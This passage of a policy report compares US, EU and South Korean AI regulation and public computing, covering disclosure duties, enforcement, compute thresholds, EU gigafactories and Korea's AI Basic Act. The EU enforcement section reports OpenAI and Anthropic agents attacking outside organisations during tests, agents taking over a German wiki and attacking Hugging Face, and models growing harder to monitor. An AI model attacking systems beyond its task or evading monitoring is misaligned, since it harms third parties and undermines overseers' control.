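| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approval before release | Keeps stronger laws | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Yes | Keeps stronger laws | None reported |

Hashim and colleagues do not describe any public computing provisions in the three December measures, and the SAFE AI Act could even restrict private computing. It would let CAISI make companies limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the "inputs" to frontier development, the most obvious of which is computing power.

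NAIRR therefore depends on separate legislation, and a Senate bill, S. 4441, would establish it. The idea has had bipartisan support for years, and Obernolte and Beyer had reintroduced a House bill to establish NAIRR, the CREATE AI Act, in March 2025. A separate bill can pass before Congress settles the argument over state laws, but it cannot attract votes for disclosure rules as CalCompute did for SB 53.

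The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, which makes broad preemption less likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The White House sets its own deadline

The administration acted faster than Congress. Days before the June draft appeared, Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government reviews of AI models, Roll Call reported. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach, which suggests that the reviews had become much less voluntary in practice by December.

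In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The June draft would have given them a year, and Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028.

The speed has drawbacks. The June draft would have required CAISI to check an auditor's independence and methods before licensing it, but no federal licensing system exists yet. Congress has set no penalty for missing the December deadline, and the administration can withdraw the deadline without a vote.

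## European Union: the AI Act and the AI gigafactories

The European Union's disclosure duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, five months before those in California's SB 53. They are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that also bans some uses of AI and regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the disclosure duties through its AI Office. The Commission also wants companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that would sell part of their capacity to governments. By early December 2026 it had not selected anyone to build them.

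### What developers must document and publish

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), all such companies have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

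Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers. For example, a French company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model needs to know the model's limits to meet its legal duties. The training-data summary is the main document for the public. In the Commission's template, developers list their main data collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC).

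Under Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that much computing costs about $174,000, so even a university group could exceed that threshold. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

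The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU because of what the model can do or how many people use it. It presumes such risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable.

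Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these obligations. The Act has no revenue test like those in California and New York, so a start-up with no sales has the same basic obligations as Google.

### How many more models the EU threshold reaches

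Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows the effect of the lower threshold. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Llama has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38 per cent of California's. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, the deadline that the news site EUbusiness reports for models on the market before 2 August 2025.

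According to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 33 models met the EU's compute threshold and two met California's, although some of the 33 may not be available in Europe.

At $2.50 per H100-hour, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Start-ups that adapt existing models have more protection, because under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, or $22 million of rented computing.

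### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how to do so. Independent experts therefore wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. One of its three chapters provides a standard documentation form. Another covers copyright and includes a promise that signatories' web crawlers will respect instructions not to collect a site's text. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

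Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a frontier AI framework. It then examines each new model for four specified dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer tests the model and compares the results with the risk levels in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer must give the AI Office a report explaining its decision by the time the model is released.

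Unlike California's law, the Code requires developers to send the full documents to the regulator, and to publish summaries only where they are needed to reduce systemic risk. The Code may therefore give officials more information than California's law does, but give the public less.

The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers the thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out.

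Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

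Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright chapter as overreach. xAI found the rules on training data and documentation harder to accept than those on catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish developers during the first year that the AI Act's duties for models applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says this access can extend to source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed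 over frontier AI.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A €15 million fine could hurt a small developer much more, since it would take 15 per cent of revenue from a company that earns €100 million.

The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss risks and safeguards with developers. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received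 additional questions. A request can lead to a formal investigation, but it is not an accusation that a company has broken the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their agents attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the two companies but said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

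The Act may not cover the attacks, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code asks signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. If the exemption applies, a developer could have strict duties for a chatbot it sells but none for a more dangerous model that escapes from its laboratory.

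The incident report in that article's title concerned OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any of the reporting deadlines applied, but OpenAI filed a report anyway.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

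Staffing could limit how far these inquiries go. The AI Office had 145 employees at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and the Commission has proposed adding 38 employees. Stan reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists, established in June, can help by issuing alerts that allow the Commission to use its investigative powers. Companies that build on general-purpose models can also report suspected violations through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

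Large fines would also strain relations with the United States, since most leading developers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU buys most of its public compute through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which pools money from the EU and participating countries. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranks among the world's top ten supercomputers. A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

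EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI factories in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment. An AI factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it, and the support is free for start-ups and small businesses. Thirteen "antennas" extend these services to other places.

The gigafactories would be much larger, and private companies would run them. The EU first planned four or five, and its early request for ideas drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. A regulation that took effect in January 2026 authorized EuroHPC to support them. On 30 July EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven, divided into medium and large sites. The main terms appear in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary outline from June.

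| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

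Participating countries must at least match the EU's money, which would bring public funding to €10 billion. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion of private investment on top. Together, these sums make up the headline figure of €30 billion. However, only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firmly committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

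The Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A medium site is assured of €100 million from the EU in its opening phase and the same from its host country, together at most 5 per cent of the total. Investors must therefore commit most of the money before they know whether the larger public contribution will arrive.

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a medium site at its minimum opening size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 116 days if it did nothing else, while New York's Empire AI would need years. But if all seven gigafactories expanded to their minimum final size, they would have a combined 600,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had slightly more than that at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had about three times as many.

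### Public customers, private owners

Companies must raise the money to build the gigafactories, and the EU and participating countries promise in advance to buy computing time once the machines work. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical analysis from a digital-policy think tank, explains that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. An equal contribution from participating countries would bring the public share to about a third.

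This arrangement protects governments from paying for a data centre that never opens. It also gives the owner a guaranteed customer, which should make borrowing easier. But as with discounted rental, the public will own nothing when the contracts end. Bidders must quote a price per chip-hour for the whole contract, and they score better if they charge public users less, so the owner bears much of the risk that costs will rise.

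Public and private users in participating countries can apply for the public share, which is aimed particularly at start-ups and small businesses. If that share were a third of a medium site's opening capacity, it could complete a 10^26 training run in about 347 days, but only if no one else used it during that time. At first, the public share would be more useful for adapting models and training smaller ones.

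The owners can sell the rest worldwide, but customers must come from EU members, participating countries or other "like-minded" states, including members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). EuroHPC must approve any high-risk access from elsewhere. Big American cloud companies may be anchor customers, large buyers whose orders help finance construction. They can run their own services on the capacity they buy, and some of the gigafactory's rules on European control may not apply to those services.

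Open Future argues that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. The objection is serious because few European customers could fill a third of such a site. But some sites might never open without large orders, and EuroHPC requires bidders that start with a few big customers to set a timetable for attracting European ones. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, also supports the project but presses EuroHPC to protect European independence when it chooses the winners, although most of the chips will be American.

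### No separate test of compliance with the AI Act

The June outline does not make funding for a gigafactory, or access to one, depend on a separate test of compliance with the AI Act. To qualify, a consortium needs average annual revenue above €200 million and experience of building and running AI data centres. EuroHPC then scores technical quality, effects on European AI, finances, size and price. Users face checks on nationality and security.

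The companies bidding for gigafactories are often not the ones with duties under the Act. A telecoms company that owns a gigafactory does not become responsible for a customer's model just by renting out the chips. Conditions on customers' access would therefore matter more than conditions on bidders, but the outline has no access condition that mentions the Act. Meta could refuse to sign the Code of Practice and still rent computing time, since American customers are eligible.

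Two other provisions come close to linking the gigafactories to the AI Act. General EU procurement rules exclude bidders guilty of grave professional misconduct, which might cover a deliberate and serious breach of the Act. Bidders can also earn points for extra services, and the outline lists compliance audits as an example. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), which authorised the gigafactories, mentions the Act in its first recital, but recitals explain a law's purpose and impose no duties. Gigafactory users must still obey the Act and would face the usual penalties for breaking it.

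### No gigafactory under construction yet

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had moved the deadline to 3 December. Companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, but governments were also behind schedule.

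On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the 3 December deadline for large sites. For technical reasons, anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again.

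By then 18 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and companies were still forming consortia. On 16 November, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) described a consortium of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. EuroHPC planned to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so the first could open in the second half of 2028. The later deadline for medium sites leaves little time to meet that schedule.

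### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission also wants to make private data centres easier to build. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In March, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2026) had set an earlier target of 2030. The plan relies heavily on simpler permits, which lower builders' costs without direct payments from taxpayers.

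The proposal would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is protected enough from foreign control. These criteria could move government contracts to European companies, while the faster permits would help any company with the money to build, including the American cloud companies. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

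### The competitiveness argument

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for changing course in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the digital revolution. About 70 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. European start-ups had less capital and faced rules that varied between countries.

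The Draghi report criticised EU technology laws for prescribing in advance how companies should avoid risks, and gave the AI Act's compute threshold as an example. It also recommended a large increase in EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI. Draghi saw cheaper computing and lighter regulation as parts of the same strategy, but did not propose trading one for the other.

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused to postpone those rules, which took effect a month later. Critics of the Act point to compliance costs and delayed product launches.

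Draghi became more specific that September, when he said the Code of Practice had helped clarify developers' responsibilities and asked for a pause only in the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in health and critical infrastructure. The Commission's next proposal divided the rules in much the same way.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. In the explanatory text, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission promises "innovation-friendly" implementation in line with the AI Continent Action Plan, which also contains the gigafactories. The EU thus offered companies simpler rules and more computing as part of one programme, although neither depended on the other.

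The main change concerned high-risk AI, such as systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late. The Commission therefore proposed that the duties should start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

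The Digital Omnibus on AI was adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline for many high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | Commission proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
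| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | Eight | No additions | Ten, with the new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

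Legislators made the Omnibus stricter than the Commission's proposal. They shortened the delay to the requirement to mark AI-generated content, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, and added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed that the office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models so that developers would not have to deal with many national regulators.

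The relief went mainly to companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions. A European firm that makes recruitment software gained 16 months, for example, while OpenAI got no extra time to document its models or report incidents. The EU responded to the competitiveness argument by delaying rules that protect job applicants and borrowers, but it kept its rules for frontier developers.

### The reply from civil society and researchers

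Civil-society groups attacked the wider package of digital amendments as soon as the Commission released it, and more than 100 of them warned of a historic rollback of digital rights. The changes to the AI Act would delay new protections for people whom an automated system wrongly rejects for a job or loan.

Researchers and safety groups focused on getting the remaining rules enforced. In an open letter before August, they asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

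The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also wanted firmer action and criticised Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack. Such companies often build on models they did not develop, so they benefit when a large developer has to explain how its model works and fix its security flaws.

Draghi's evidence does not show that the model duties held Europe back. The American lead he described developed before the Act became law, and the duties apply equally to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Earlier European laws, particularly on data protection, could have contributed to the gap. But a shortage of capital and computing was already enough to make it hard for a start-up to train a frontier model, and exempting the start-up from paperwork would not have given it the chips it needed.

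A second open letter, in November 2026, addressed the quality of disclosure. In it, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also noted that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' declarations about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about training compute and test results.

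The gigafactories could supply some of the computing for such checks, since governments will already have bought time on them. Unlike the US draft's plan for NAIRR, the June outline reserves none of that time for safety research. The AI Office would also need access to developers' models, which it can now demand, and enough engineers to run the checks.

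## South Korea: one law for promotion and safety

South Korea subsidises and regulates AI under one statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, directs the government to support the industry and imposes safety and disclosure duties on companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) is in charge of both. The ministry also plans to invest in 2027 in developing a frontier model, so the state could become part-owner of a developer that the ministry has to supervise.

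### Support for data centres, data and small firms

The Act is mainly industrial policy. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center think tank, Lee (2026) reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of it promotes the industry. The law firm Cooley says the government must support areas including research, data centres, small businesses and entrepreneurship. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, adds data infrastructure, worker training and help with selling abroad.

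The yearly budget determines how much support companies get. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for the ministry's AI programmes, an increase of about 85 per cent (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

The largest data-centre project is the National AI Computing Centre in Haenam, in the south-west. Builders broke ground on 3 August 2026 and should finish in 2028. It will cost about 2.5 trillion won and hold 15,000 AI chips, some of them Korean designs, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. The ministry, a state investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT services company, set up a joint company to build and run it. Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder, and its consortium was the only bidder.

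The centre is meant for start-ups, small businesses, universities and research institutes, and the government is planning vouchers and discounts for those that could not otherwise afford it. Some capacity should be available in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre. The consortium also includes Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, which sell AI services, so a start-up may have to rent chips from a company part-owned by its competitors.

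Start-ups worry about who will get the chips. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should publish its allocation rules early and reserve a share for small companies and university laboratories. He also wants public bodies to buy Korean AI services instead of building their own chatbots, so that start-ups can show other customers a sales record. An amendment in force since 21 July 2026 partly meets this request by requiring public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

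### Three sets of duties

The Act regulates companies that develop AI and companies that build it into their products or services. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users.

| Type of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance, label the output, and clearly mark realistic fakes |
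| High-impact AI | Systems that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring | Explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| High-performance AI | Systems that meet a test in the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry |

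The labelling duty affects the most companies. A shop that adds another firm's language model to its customer-service chatbot has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Under the ministry's guidance, content that leaves the service needs a clearer label, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An on-screen notice may be enough for a chatbot or a game, but not for a realistic video that users can download.

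Companies must decide whether a product is high-impact before they offer it, and they can ask the ministry if they are unsure. For a high-impact product, they must give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them, and a summary of the training data. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have to tell a rejected applicant which criteria counted most.

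In South Korea, developers of high-performance models report to the ministry, whereas California makes large developers publish their frameworks. The Korean public therefore relies more on the ministry to notice a weak safety plan and act on it.

### The test for a high-performance model

The compute threshold is a total of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the same as California's. Lee's paper incorrectly describes it as a speed, in operations per second.

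According to the International Trade Administration, a system must meet two criteria besides passing the threshold: it must use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

Jie reported that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the test when the Act took effect. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about five times the compute threshold, so the government either used different estimates or thought that such models failed one of the other two conditions. If Grok 4 was not advanced enough or did not affect rights broadly enough, few models from that time could have qualified.

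The government made that assessment in January 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for AI, said in October that competition had entered a completely different phase after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The claim that no model uses state-of-the-art technology would now be hard to defend.

Officials called the safety duty for frontier models a world first. The EU's similar duties had in fact taken effect five months earlier.

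### The grace period and the fine

The ministry promised that for at least one year it would advise companies instead of investigating or fining them, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. This grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. California can fine a large developer about 50 times as much for one violation. According to Jie, the ministry will first order a company to correct a problem and will fine it only if it ignores the order. Cooley's list of finable offences also includes failing to tell users about AI and, for large foreign companies without a Korean office, failing to appoint a local representative. The list does not include a poor risk assessment of a high-performance model,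 so a developer that neglected its safety duty would probably pay nothing unless it also ignored an order from the ministry.

The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. For a company with millions of Korean users, a week's suspension could cost far more than 30 million won. But officials may hesitate to take such a drastic step over a missing document. Lee recommends phasing in larger fines instead of extending the grace period.

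### What start-ups and civil society object to

In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply. Lee traces much of the difficulty to the term "high-impact". The decree leaves the ministry to judge each system by its purpose, how widely people use it, and how severe and frequent the risks to rights are. The Act also applies to companies of every size, including those with no legal department.

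The survey is good evidence of confusion among start-ups, but it does not show that the Act slowed anyone down, because they answered it before the law took effect, while the decree was still a draft. 이데일리 reported in July 2026 that the industry was still unsure how to tell whether a system was high-impact.

Official explanations have not made it much easier to tell which systems count as high-impact. In January the government described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said no Korean service qualified, though highly automated cars might in future. Yet a lawyer's column, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, advises companies to examine any AI that strongly influences decisions about loans, insurance, jobs or medical care. A start-up selling recruitment software could reasonably conclude from the government's description that it is exempt, but the column would give it reason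 to seek legal advice.

Large companies also want changes. According to 박's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026), the Korea Economic Association, a big-business federation, asked for 19 revisions in October and objected that the rules treat AI used only inside a company the same way as AI sold to customers. Under the narrower reading in the lawyer's column, a company does not come under the Act merely because employees use a chatbot to summarise internal documents. If that reading is right, clearer guidance would address part of the federation's complaint without changing the law.

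Civil-society groups think the Act doesn't protect people enough. The national human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would leave loopholes. Lee gives the example of sexual images that xAI's Grok made from ordinary photographs in January 2026. The Act would require a watermark on such an image, but the person in it would have to rely on other laws for any further protection.

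### The national foundation model project

The government began subsidising Korean language models before the Act took effect. In June 2025 it launched a contest to develop a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage, giving the remaining teams more computing. By August 2026 three were left: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

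Naver and Kakao, two of the country's best-known technology companies, were among those eliminated for failing to meet the criteria. Ryu later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the losers. In August, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

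The contest also spread its chips thinly, with each finalist due to receive about 1,000 for the whole of 2027. At the speed of an H100, 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so this subsidy alone could not have taken a company to the Act's compute threshold. Ryu said in an interview that support on this scale could not produce a frontier model (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*).

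In September, reports that the ministry might cancel the final round alarmed the companies, which had already committed people and money. Bae promised to finish the round. The ministry now expects to name two finalists in February 2027 and wants their models to serve particular industries and public services. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed since 2025. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already improving then and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

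### The 2027 frontier project

The ministry's new plan concentrates 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in a separate frontier project from March 2027. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Private investors must match the state's money, and a lawmaker put their expected share at 11 trillion won.

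The chip budget comes to about 390 million won per chip, which presumably includes servers and other equipment. The maximum fine under the Act would pay for about 8 per cent of one chip, and the whole project will cost the state more than 150,000 times as much as that fine.

The data budget is expected to buy about one trillion tokens of high-quality material, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Meta used more than 15 times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the purchase would only supplement ordinary web text.

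Experts doubt that South Korea needs both projects. In Lee (2026), *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies would choose the frontier model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data. The ministry replies that many industries need cheaper, specialised models. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the state should pay to train them separately if developers could adapt a frontier model.

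### How long 10,000 chips would need

Nvidia's published specifications give a Rubin chip about 4×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly four times the H100's speed. At 40 per cent efficiency, 10,000 chips would perform 1.6×10^19 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (1.6×10^19) = 6.25×10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

Developers can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but much faster. Nvidia gives about 17.5×10^15 operations a second for this.

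| Speed of each chip | Days at 40% efficiency | Days at 30% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than an H100 | 289 | 386 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 72 | 96 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17 | 22 |

A state-funded developer could therefore reach the compute threshold in its first year, even if the chips fell well short of their advertised speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the full cluster could perform about 5×10^26 operations in a year. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, but the company would reach the threshold by using a fifth of that computing on its final model. Chips bought with private money would make this easier.

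Whether the model met the other two conditions would be a matter of judgment. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung wants it to reach world-leading performance. Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese models.

If the project succeeds only on Ryu's terms, the developer could argue that its model is exempt because it is a step behind the state of the art. The developer would find it harder to dispute the model's impact on rights, because the government wants a national model that solves a wide range of problems. The ministry would then have to decide whether a model it had promoted as a strategic asset was advanced enough to regulate.

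### One ministry as funder and supervisor

The ministry's two roles create a conflict of interest. It will choose who receives the frontier money, and it wants the project to succeed. It also advises companies on whether the duties apply to them, receives their safety reports, issues corrective orders and imposes fines. It could be lenient with a developer in which the state owns shares, or strict with that developer's foreign competitors. Companies hoping for subsidised chips may hesitate to challenge its decisions.

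The same problem arises outside the frontier project. In August 2026 the ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide free or subsidised AI services to the public, with a 2027 budget of 250 billion won and capacity for 10 million users a day. The Act's labelling duties already apply to such chatbots. If one of them failed to label its output, the ministry would have to act against a service it had commissioned.

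Combining the roles has some advantages. Officials who fund models learn how developers build them, and small companies have one office to deal with. An investor can demand things that a regulator cannot. The ministry could make outside safety tests a condition of its investment, and a company waiting for trillions of won would take that more seriously than a 30-million-won fine. But the ministry would have to write that condition into the terms, and by late October it had not settled the project's structure.

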